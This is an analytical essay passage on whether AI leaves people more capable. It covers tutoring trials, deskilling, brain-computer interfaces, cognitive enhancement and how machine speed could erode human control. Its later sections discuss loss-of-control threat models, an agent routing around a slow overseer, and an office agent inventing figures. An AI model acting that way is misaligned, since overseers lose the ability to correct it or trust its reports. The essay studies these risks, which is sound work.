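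According to The Hechinger Report's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* (2024), students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on the test. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems, but did no better on the test than those without AI. The first group didn't think they had learned less, and the second thought they had done significantly better. The 2023 chatbot was right only about half the time, so its errors may account for some of the lost learning. Current models make far fewer errors, but many students had simply asked for the answer, which a more accurate model makes more tempting.

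Three large randomised trials reported in 2026 had different results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports an eight-week trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Pairs of students worked with Google's AI tutor in lessons planned by their teachers, who then led a class discussion. Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with classes that had ordinary lessons, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm set the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used the tutor. Students who started out stronger gained more. By the trial's estimate, a student who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 standard deviations.

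In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Those in the AI group did remedial mathematics on Khan Academy, a practice website, with an AI tutor that coached them without giving answers. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year, about what earlier research predicts for the same website without AI. Nearly all of them tried the tutor, but the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The programme cost about $15 per student per year, whereas intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars for an average gain of roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

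Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors at the University of Maryland to teach with or without an AI study assistant in autumn 2025 (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Students with access also participated less in online coursework. About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

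| Trial | How students used the AI | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | In pairs, in lessons their teachers planned | +0.26 in eight weeks |
| Tennessee | Seldom, though it was one click away | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year |
| Maryland | About 15% used it at all | −0.37 in final grades |

The Maryland result is difficult to interpret. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that so few students used the assistant that an effect close to zero would be expected. Playtech's *AI la facultate* gives the loss as 4.12 points out of 100. If only users lost points, they would have lost about 28 each on average, which isn't credible for an assistant that many of them opened once. The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, suggested in Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026)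 that offering the assistant may have signalled that AI was acceptable and so led students to other chatbots. That is possible, but the trial did not measure it. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards answers instead of giving them, so the trial is weak evidence about AI tutoring of any kind.

AI can also replace one person while enhancing another, as when it takes over a tutor's job and the student still learns. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students from a wide range of subjects to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and measured their gains on the GRE, an entrance test for graduate study. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains.

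### Losing a skill

Relying on AI may keep students from gaining a skill, and it may also cause experts to lose one they already have. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction, 1,443 in total. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

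Numerous trials have shown that AI helps doctors find more adenomas while they are using it, according to Scimex. A hospital could therefore see better results overall while its doctors became worse at working without it, and discover this only when the system failed or could not handle a case.

The study is observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The estimate is also imprecise, with HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* giving a range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on later research by Okumura and colleagues, draws the opposite conclusion about the same kind of AI. Deskilling among doctors is a plausible danger that researchers have observed once. A hospital could check for it cheaply by tracking doctors' results with the AI switched off.

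For programmers, the better evidence is about learning new skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the developers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant didn't make them significantly faster on average. Some saved time by handing over all the coding, but they learned little. Those who asked the assistant about concepts or had it explain its code did much better on the quiz. One short session can't show what happens over a career, but it suggests that a programmer can finish a job with AI and still be unable to find the faults in the code, which matters if the programmer is left to check the machine's work.

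### Understanding a machine's proof

In mathematics, people can have a result without understanding it, because Lean can certify a theorem even if nobody knows why it is true. Two AI proofs from the autumn of 2026 show that experts can get both the result and an understanding of it.

In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, by the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted two long-standing assumptions about how hard certain problems are for computers. One problem is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that this takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, but the new method needs about n^1.9992. According to a note on the paper by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman then simplified and strengthened it. Strengthening a proof requires seeing which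 steps are essential and which could be improved, so the two researchers did more than copy the model, like a Go player who finds a good move that the program would not have chosen.

The second proof settled the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. It implies that quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. The Quantum Insider reported in November that a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean had certified the proof, so nobody had to follow the argument to be sure of the result. Human experts worked through it anyway and understood it, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

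The people in both cases were leading specialists who already cared about the problems. Less famous theorems may not find such readers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months of 2026, mostly thanks to AI. Software can check proofs at that rate, but the number of people able to understand a new proof grows slowly. Mathematicians can build on a theorem once they know it is true, but they need to understand its proof to apply the method to another problem.

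Following a proof is also easier than finding one, so a mathematician who understands every step of a machine's proof may be no better at finding the next proof. In Go, researchers could use 71 years of recorded moves to test whether players' own decisions had improved. Mathematics has no comparable record, so while there is evidence so far that experts gain understanding of particular results, it is unknown whether they also become better mathematicians.

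### Which kinds of use leave people more capable?

Whether people become more capable seems to depend more on how much thinking they still do than on how good the machine is. IBTimes UK's *Major Study Reveals 20% Exam Score Drop Among Students* reports on the largest study of homework, in which David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu tracked 26,811 pupils in a county in central China. Pupils who used AI cut their time per assignment from 64 minutes to 45 and raised their homework scores by 18%. Within six months, their exam scores had fallen by 20% relative to pupils who didn't use it.

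Pupils who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users lost comparatively little. Pupils chose how to use it, so those who kept working may have been more diligent anyway. But the pattern fits the Turkish experiment, which assigned the chatbot at random. The time a machine saves a learner may be time they would have spent learning.

Teachers can design a tool so that students still have to think. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied about 7,200 students in applied science, technology and mathematics courses. The researchers helped instructors build AI tools for their own classes, including practice tutors, simulations and role-plays, and randomly chose which classes got them first. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer.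 Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.59. The trial was too small to show which designs worked best, so the requirement to try first is a likely but unproven cause.

Other experiments also suggest that structured use helps more than access alone. In a field experiment at a university, the economist Sebastian Gallegos found gains of 0.21 standard deviations, which he attributes less to adopting an AI assistant than to guidance on how to use it. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested AI help with more than 6,000 middle-school students. A week later, the most promising results came from combining AI help with a requirement to master each exercise before moving on, though the gains were only marginally significant.

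Tighter restrictions do not always help. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) compared three groups among 334 university students. One group had only a textbook, another could use an AI tutor after first reading the textbook by themselves, and the third had both from the start. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and the students with unrestricted access did better than those who had to read first. These students had a reason to use the tutor for learning because they were preparing for an exam that rewarded them for doing well, while the Turkish teenagers working on practice problems had less reason to resist asking for the answers.

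People's existing skill also matters. The people who improved on the AI's judgement of birds were better at the task than the AI, and in Sierra Leone the stronger students gained most. The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a trial in which 193 teachers in Turkey either received an AI assistant for preparing lessons or carried on as usual. Average exam results did not change overall, but they fell among students of the teachers whose classes had been weaker before. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suspects that stronger teachers revise what the AI produces and weaker ones use it as it is. If he is right, the same machine could make able people more able and leave others further behind. Skill does not protect people who stop practising, though, since high achievers were among those who lost most in the Chinese study.

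For some tasks a person may reasonably want only the result. A patient wants the doctor to find the growth, whether or not the doctor could have found it alone. Handing such work to a machine is sensible if the machine is reliable and always available, and if someone can still tell when it is wrong. To be able to tell, people must keep up the skill in some other way. Aviation has faced this problem for longer than medicine. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot because they had come to rely on it too much. Doctors could likewise set aside some cases to do unaided. But the Polish doctors' detection rate fell in the colonoscopies they were still performing without AI, so a modest amount of unaided work may not be enough.

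## Could people enhance their own minds enough to keep up?

A Go player who has studied with a superhuman program plays better but still thinks at human speed. Some engineers and philosophers therefore want to enhance people much further as machines improve, so that nobody has to choose between limiting fast machines and falling behind them. Early proposals gave people better tools without changing the brain, while later ones would connect the brain to a computer, alter it or copy it.

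### Partnership with computers

In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he spent hours plotting graphs that he could then read at a glance. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. A computer that did his 85% instantly would have made him at most 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as fast, because the other 15% would still have taken as long as before.

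Licklider also saw that people and computers worked at different speeds. A large computer of 1960 was too fast and too expensive to be left idle while one person thought, so he wanted many people to share it. Sharing would keep the computer busy but wouldn't make anyone think faster. He conceded that machines might one day outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking, but defended symbiosis as the best arrangement for the interim, which might last 10 years or 500.

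In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) treated tools, language and working methods as parts of one system that determines how well a person can think. A version published the next year, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, defines augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. To show how much depends on tools, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. Someone with only such pencils would write fewer notes and drafts, and so would think differently. Engelbart also observed that people can affect the world only through their muscles, which he called "limited motor channels". He wanted to improve the tools people operate with their muscles, whereas the makers of brain implants want to bypass the muscles.

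In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) called this approach intelligence amplification and compared it with building an autonomous AI. He expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and thought competition would defeat any ban on it. He thought amplification would be much easier than building an autonomous AI, because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems. He had also hoped to show that it was clearly safer, but was no longer sure by the end of the essay. One of his reviewers warned that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that a machine designed from scratch might be kinder than a mind that evolved through deadly competition. He still argued that amplification would give people more options and a part in whatever came next.

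Vinge suggested, among other projects, letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won such a tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Licklider's interim was short in chess. A good human partner made a chess program stronger for some years, but then the programs improved so much that people had little left to add. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in other tasks where the AI was better alone.

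### Connecting the brain to a computer

Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to build brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain and turn them into commands or words. Beyond their medical uses, he argues that they could speed up communication between people and machines. He says people with phones are already partly machine, but they send information more slowly than they receive it, because they take in pictures quickly and reply with their thumbs. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that for an AI exchanging trillions of bits per second, communicating with a person would be like talking to a tree. He hopes a faster connection would align AI more closely with what people want.

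In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts that tiny robots in blood vessels will connect the brain to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and that this will multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. People would then keep up with AI because most of their thinking would happen on those computers.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that a merger of humans and machines was the best scenario for humanity, according to Inc. Russia. He has since co-founded Merge Labs to pursue it. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports that the company announced $252 million of funding in January 2026. Merge Labs aims to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound, without putting implants into brain tissue, and says the effort will take "decades rather than years".

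The human results so far come from people with severe paralysis or loss of speech. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, software estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he intends, and a language model then finds the most likely words. Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 words per minute, and kept a full-time job.

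Accuracy depends on the task. When he repeated sentences shown on a screen, the system eventually got more than 99% of the words right. In everyday use, he rated 53% of sentences as entirely correct without edits and corrected another 13%. With an earlier version of the software, mouthing words silently was faster than voicing them (50 words per minute against 31), but accuracy fell from over 99% to 96.5%.

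Other systems let people type by trying to move their fingers. One participant reached 22 words per minute with 1.6% of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Neuralink's participants have reached 40 words per minute, and the company is aiming for 140, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). The last column of the table uses the earlier estimate of one bit per character and five characters per word.

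| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted finger movements (Brown University) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Imagined finger movements (Neuralink) | 40 | 3.3 |
| Attempted speech (Card and colleagues) | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink's goal for speech | 140 | 12 |
| A healthy person narrating aloud | 160 | 13 |

Rates are somewhat higher for moving a cursor. Neuralink says a healthy person using a mouse reaches 8 to 10 bits per second, and that one of its participants passed 10 within his first week. The record in 2017 was 3.7, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. The best result has therefore risen roughly threefold in nine years. Musk predicted in 2024 that implants would beat the record by orders of magnitude. Paradromics, a rival company, advertises more than 200 bits per second, but that figure comes from a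 test done before the device's first long-term implant in a person. The test measured how much information the electrodes can collect, which may be far more than a person can deliberately express.

These implants have restored abilities that people had lost, which has made an enormous difference to the man with ALS. None has yet let anyone communicate faster than a healthy person can by speaking or using a mouse, as Zheng and Meister's estimate of about 10 bits per second for human behaviour would predict. An implant user who sustained 50 or 100 bits per second on a meaningful task would refute that estimate. For now, Claude Fable 5.1 writes about 50 times as fast as the man with ALS, and it would write 20 times as fast as a person who reached Neuralink's goal.

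### The slowest link

Even a perfect connection would do little to shorten the time a person needs to understand an AI's work. Suppose a person must approve every step an AI agent takes. The agent needs 1 second for each step, and the person needs 25 seconds to understand it and 5 to reply.

| Arrangement | Steps per hour |
|---|---|
| Person approves every step | 116 |
| Same, but the agent works instantly | 120 |
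| Same as the first, but an implant cuts the reply to half a second | 136 |
| Person approves one step in a hundred | about 2,770 |

The implant helps more than the faster agent, but most of the delay is the person's thinking, which neither shortens. The large gain in speed comes from asking the person less often, but then the person has no part in 99 of every 100 steps. A joint system therefore runs at roughly human speed unless it leaves the person out.

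Neuralink has connected an implant user to an AI agent. In October 2026 its engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a participant who had lost his speech. He can now think the words "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent running Grok, an AI model from Musk's company xAI, carries it out on his computer, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*. This is a prototype used by one man, and Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that the company has published no figures for its speed or accuracy. It could be a great help to someone who can't use a keyboard. But once the task has begun, he is in the same position as a user who typed the request, because the agent makes its own choices at its own pace.

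Some enthusiasts think that a close enough connection would change this. Naomi Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, predicts that AI will become an extension of its user rather than a coworker that people desperately try to keep up with. Her new employer, Conduit, trains models to turn brain recordings made without surgery into text. In her sketch of a morning in 2027, she glances at a confusing plot, a headband picks up her reaction, and an agent relabels the plot. Later, while making coffee, she thinks briefly about a lunch meeting, and the agent decides to update a figure she might want to show there. This would spare her the work of giving instructions, but she would have no more time to judge what the agent had done, and the agent would make more of the decisions about what she wanted.

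A better reply is that people can stay in charge without approving every step. Licklider observed that people usually give one another goals, while the computers of his day needed every step spelled out. An employer can direct a hundred employees without following each one's work. That is true, but it is delegation, which people can do nearly as well with a keyboard as with an implant. It works only if the machine pursues the goal its user meant and refers the right decisions back to the user.

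Kurzweil's view suggests a more radical answer, that the fast AI would be part of the person. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a notebook someone constantly relies on can count as part of that person's memory. If an AI can count as part of a person in the same way, the person isn't left behind. But unlike a notebook, the AI would make plans. If the brain made only one decision in a thousand, it would still matter whether the person would have wanted the other 999, and counting the AI as part of the person doesn't guarantee that.

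### Changing or copying the brain

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubts that brain implants will do much for healthy people. Surgery can cause bleeding and infection, and a screen or a pair of headphones supplies most of the same benefits without surgery. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and the brain has areas that evolved to interpret them. People are limited by their ability to make sense of the data, so sending in more would help little unless the rest of the brain improved. People also couldn't simply download knowledge, because each brain stores ideas in its own pattern of connections.

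The medical part of this objection may be weakening. Neuralink changed its methods after some of the threads in its first patient pulled back from his brain. It reports a better signal in 18 of the next 20 participants and no serious harm from the device, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), though these are the company's own figures for a small group. In November 2026, US regulators approved Neuralink's first pivotal trial, a larger study that could support an application to sell the implant (Hollie Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). But a safe implant would still be connected to a brain that thinks no faster, which is Bostrom's main objection.

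One answer is to change the brain itself. Vinge thought it would be extremely hard to add a fast channel to an adult brain on top of the existing senses. He suggested experiments in which the connection was present while an animal embryo's brain was forming, so that the brain might grow to use it. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes another approach, which Neuralink patented in November 2026. Neurons grown outside the body would be laid on the surface of the brain and grow into it. A device would read them with a camera or electrodes and signal to them with light. The patent doesn't show that this works in people. The approach is meant to provide a better connection, and whether added neurons could also improve thinking is unknown.

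Genetic selection would change the brain before birth. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) that choosing the best of 10 embryos could add at most about 11.5 IQ points on average, and the best of 100 about 19. These upper limits assume much better knowledge of the relevant genes than anyone had in 2014. A child conceived in 2027 would not be ready for a research career until about 2050. Selection would also mainly improve the quality of thought, because a cleverer person needs fewer attempts to solve a problem but has neurons that fire at about the same rate as anyone else's.

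Uploading, which means emulating a particular person's brain, is the only one of these proposals that directly addresses the slowness of human thought, because an emulation runs faster on faster hardware. It is also the furthest from being achieved. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram alone does not show how each cell behaves. If uploading did work, only the copy, not the original person, would keep up with the machines. Everyone else would then have to deal with another very fast mind, though one with human motives.

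### Enhancing people before building superintelligence

The slowest-link argument is about people who share control with a running machine, so it doesn't apply to people who finish their work before anyone switches the machine on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want a worldwide halt to superintelligence because they think nobody today could keep it from killing everyone. They also favour making people more intelligent, because they think alignment is too hard for today's researchers, who can't reliably tell a sound plan from a hopeless one and may get only one attempt. Much smarter people might solve the problem, or at least know when they hadn't. Such people would also start with human values, which nobody yet knows how to give a machine.

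Caution about AI and enthusiasm for enhancement are therefore compatible, and in this plan enhancement depends on the halt. The enhanced researchers would need better judgement and enough time, but they wouldn't need to match a machine's speed. The halt is supposed to give them the time, and it would have to last for decades if the method were embryo selection. Treatments for adults could be quicker, but none has yet produced people far more able than today's best scientists. Vinge's doubt about bans is also a serious problem for this plan, since one country that kept building AI could overtake the enhanced researchers before they had finished.

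### Would cleverer people be more dangerous?

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu raise a different objection in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008). Intelligence helps people achieve good and bad aims alike. It is usually easier to do great harm than equally great good, since one person can kill many people far more easily than save as many. As science advances, smaller groups gain the means to cause mass death, and cognitive enhancement would speed up that advance. A few malicious people could then cause a catastrophe, even if everyone else were decent.

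The argument depends on how many people are able to cause great harm. Suppose one person in ten million would release a deadly pathogen if able to make one. If 1,000 people have the skill, there is about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the group includes such a person, but if 100 million have it, there will be about ten. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that cognitive enhancement also has benefits, and they don't try to settle whether these outweigh the risks. They conclude that research on it must be accompanied by research on moral enhancement, which would make people more altruistic and fair, though they think effective biological methods are probably a long way off.

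The philosopher John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that better reasoning can itself make people morally better, because prejudices such as racism rest partly on false beliefs. That may be true of prejudice, but a person who wants to kill can also reason well about how to do it. A stronger reply is that cleverer people would also develop vaccines and other defences. But an attacker needs to succeed only once, and whether the defences would be ready in time depends on the weapon.

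Yudkowsky and Soares's plan partly avoids the objection, because it could work with a few hundred carefully chosen researchers, and enhancing fewer people makes it less likely that one of them is malicious. But it would also concentrate power, since a few hundred people with unmatched abilities would be close to the elite that Vinge's reviewer feared. The risk from malicious people can also grow without anyone changing their brain, because a capable AI agent that anyone can use raises people's abilities without changing their morals.

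Bostrom and Toby Ord suspect that much resistance to enhancement is attachment to the status quo. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), they propose checking for this by asking anyone who thinks raising human intelligence would be bad whether lowering it would be good. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad should explain why the present level is about the best one, and being unable to do so is a reason to suspect bias.

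A second version deals with people who object to the change more than to the result. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's brain slightly, so doctors offset it with a permanent treatment that raises intelligence by the same amount. Years later the poison disappears, and people will become cleverer than they ever were unless someone acts. Hardly anyone would want to put poison back in the water. Anyone who would accept the higher intelligence in that case needs some other reason to refuse enhancement in our actual situation.

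The test shifts the burden of proof, and Bostrom and Ord accept that opponents can sometimes meet it, for example by pointing to the risks or costs of the transition. A defender of Persson and Savulescu could answer that people need all the intelligence they have to manage existing nuclear weapons and reactors, while more intelligence would bring new weapons before it brought more restraint. That would explain why raising and lowering intelligence both look bad at the moment. The argument would lose its force if moral enhancement or better defences came first. The test compares levels of intelligence and does little to settle how quickly to move between them, so someone could welcome a much cleverer population in a century and still oppose trying to create one in ten years.

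## Why might speed alone weaken human control?

These enhancements are unlikely to make people think much faster soon, so people will have to control fast machines at ordinary human speed. A machine might escape control simply because it finishes acting before anyone can respond, even if it is no cleverer than people and has no harmful aims.

### Wiener's argument

Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he disputed the common reassurance that because people make machines, they can always step in and change what a machine is doing. His objection doesn't require machines to be cleverer than people.

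In 1960, machines already did some tasks much faster and more precisely than people. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but they might not do so before the machine finished its work, or even within years or generations. Criticism after that point can't change the result. He compared this with driving, where a car may hit a wall before the driver reacts, even though the driver is much cleverer than the car and the brakes may work perfectly. Wiener argued that people's understanding of their machines must keep pace with the machines' performance to prevent disasters.

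One of Wiener's examples was a checkers (draughts) program that adjusted its strategy using the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that the makers of such programs don't have fully effective control over them. That is too strong for this case, because people can often stop a machine even when they can't predict its next move. This program could only move pieces on a board, so its unexpected moves did no damage, and its maker could switch it off at any time.

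But a switch is useful only to someone who knows when to use it. Wiener compared people in charge of a fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but can't stand up because they get no signals about the position of their limbs. If a machine works through its data faster than anyone can follow, people may not find out until too late that they should have turned it off. Wiener also described a bottle factory run by a program that maximises production. The owner could go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of bottles nobody will buy, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. This can happen even if no step in the factory is very fast, as long as bottles pile up faster than the owner learns about sales.

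Later research on control supports this part of the argument. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) describe control as a repeating loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. People can lose control through a failure at any of these points. The failures the researchers list include relying on indicators that lag behind events, as the bottle maker did. The researchers also conclude that people can lose some control to AI that is far below superintelligence.

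Wiener concluded that if people use a machine that acts so quickly and irrevocably that they won't have the information to intervene before it finishes, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a machine that learned to fight by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival.

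The condition applies only when the action is both fast and irrevocable, so besides getting the purpose exactly right, people can meet the danger by slowing the action down or making it reversible. For example, a program that drafts a million letters in a minute does no harm until it sends them. It is still an open question whether people would need to control a machine that had the right purpose.

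Wiener thought the same trouble arises whenever two partners work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. Science, for example, moves so slowly compared with a human life that a scientist sees only a small part of where it is going. He warned against assuming that "the faster we rush ahead" to use new powers, the better. His warning also applies to hopes for rapid discovery, since a society could receive inventions faster than it could judge their effects.

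### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who wrote the checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. In the extract printed in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people have put into it comes out. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified, and it can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed.

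That machines have no will is a good answer to the fear that they will rebel, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on their having one. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it, and ruins the owner by continuing. An obedient machine can do great damage before its user realises that the order was a mistake.

Samuel's account also fits learning systems poorly. Developers choose a language model's data and training method, and training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well. Nobody writes the rules by which the model answers a question, and nobody told the office agent described earlier to invent figures for the bills it couldn't read. Someone could defend Samuel by counting the training itself as the instruction. People would then still have put in everything that came out, but they wouldn't know what they had put in until they had tested the result,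 which takes time.

Samuel's point about responsibility still holds. People choose how to train a machine, what to ask of it and what to connect it to, so they can't excuse a disaster by blaming the machine's will. Samuel (1981) was still making this point two decades later, in comments on another of Wiener's papers. He granted that computers were a million times faster than the brain, but called Wiener's fears largely unjustified and accused his followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". He was right that computers had done far more good than harm. But by his own account they were mainly storing and processing information, and the fully automatic factory did not yet exist. His evidence therefore came from machines that were fast but could do little in the world without a person.

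### The arithmetic of delay

Let d be the time people need to notice a problem, understand it and act. In that time, a machine with a speed ratio of k does this much work, measured in hours of human work:

k × d

If people need 10 minutes to correct a machine that works 50 times as fast as they do, it does 500 minutes of work, or over 8 hours, before the correction reaches it. At 8.5 times human speed, the ratio measured for office agents on the tasks they completed, it does 85 minutes of work. A thousand copies working at human speed do about 167 hours of work in the same 10 minutes. But each copy has only those 10 minutes to respond to what people last did, while a single machine at 50 times human speed has the equivalent of over 8 hours.

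A lot of work isn't necessarily a lot of harm. Let t be the time from the start of a harmful act until it becomes irreversible. People can prevent the harm only if t is longer than d. Part of t is thinking, which a fast machine shortens, and the rest is bottlenecks, which it does not. If the act needs w hours of human thinking and its bottlenecks take b hours:

t = w/k + b

The table uses invented figures for three harmful acts and assumes that people need one hour to respond.

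| Act | Thinking (w) | Bottlenecks (b) | Time at k = 1 | Time at k = 50 | Preventable at k = 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a firm's records and backups | 5 hours | none | 5 hours | 6 minutes | No |
| Breaking into a network and copying its data | 40 hours | 30 minutes | 40.5 hours | 78 minutes | Just |
| Making a poison in a laboratory | 400 hours | 3 weeks | over 5 weeks | just over 3 weeks | Yes |

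If the machine thought at human speed, people could stop all three acts. At 50 times that speed, they could no longer save the records, even though the machine would be no cleverer and its aims would be the same. At 100 times, the break-in would take 54 minutes, and they would be too late to stop that as well. They would have time to stop the poison however fast the machine thought, because the laboratory work alone takes much longer than an hour. So the delay argument is strong for harm done entirely through computers and much weaker for harm that requires slow physical steps.

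These figures are optimistic because d is fixed at one hour, but people need longer to understand what went wrong when a machine has done more. A model that writes twelve times as fast as a person reads produces twelve hours of reading every hour, so an overseer who tries to read everything keeps falling further behind. An act that gives no early sign is worse still, because noticing it may take longer than all the rest of the response. For example, if a poisoning takes three weeks of laboratory work to prepare, that delay doesn't protect anyone when the poisoning itself is the first sign of trouble.

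A late correction can also do damage. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply a method for engineering safety-critical systems to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They point out that an action that would have been safe at one moment may be hazardous if it comes too late or in the wrong order. Cutting the power is sensible before a program starts moving a bank's accounts to a new system, but could be disastrous halfway through. Barrett and colleagues also expect poor predictions from controllers who must rely on them because they can't react in time. Wiener's condition on purposes requires such a prediction, since people have to know in advance that they will approve of whatever the machine does.

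### A chief executive at one-fiftieth speed

The physicist Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technologies. In November 2025 he published *Control Inversion*, which argues that superintelligent AI would take power from people instead of giving it to them. It includes a thought experiment about a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of a rapidly growing company.

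| Time for the chief executive | Time for the company |
|---|---|
| A 5-minute reply | just over 4 hours |
| A 1-hour meeting | 50 hours |
| An 8-hour night | 400 hours, or ten 40-hour working weeks |
| A week | 350 days |

The staff are loyal and want to do what the boss would want. But a manager who thinks of an urgent question just after the boss has gone to bed would have to wait 400 hours for the answer, so it is sensible to guess. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, retells the story in *Import AI 435* and found the argument quite persuasive. In his retelling, the company develops well-meaning ways to "route around" the boss and tries to move as much authority as it can to people who work at its own pace.

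Speaking to Greenberg (2025) in *AI: Autonomous or controllable? Pick one*, Aguirre gave a similar example with himself as the fast worker. Suppose someone much slower asks him to invent a fusion reactor. He wants to know whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100, but the answer would take hours or days to arrive. He would probably make that decision and many others himself, because otherwise he could hardly get anything done.

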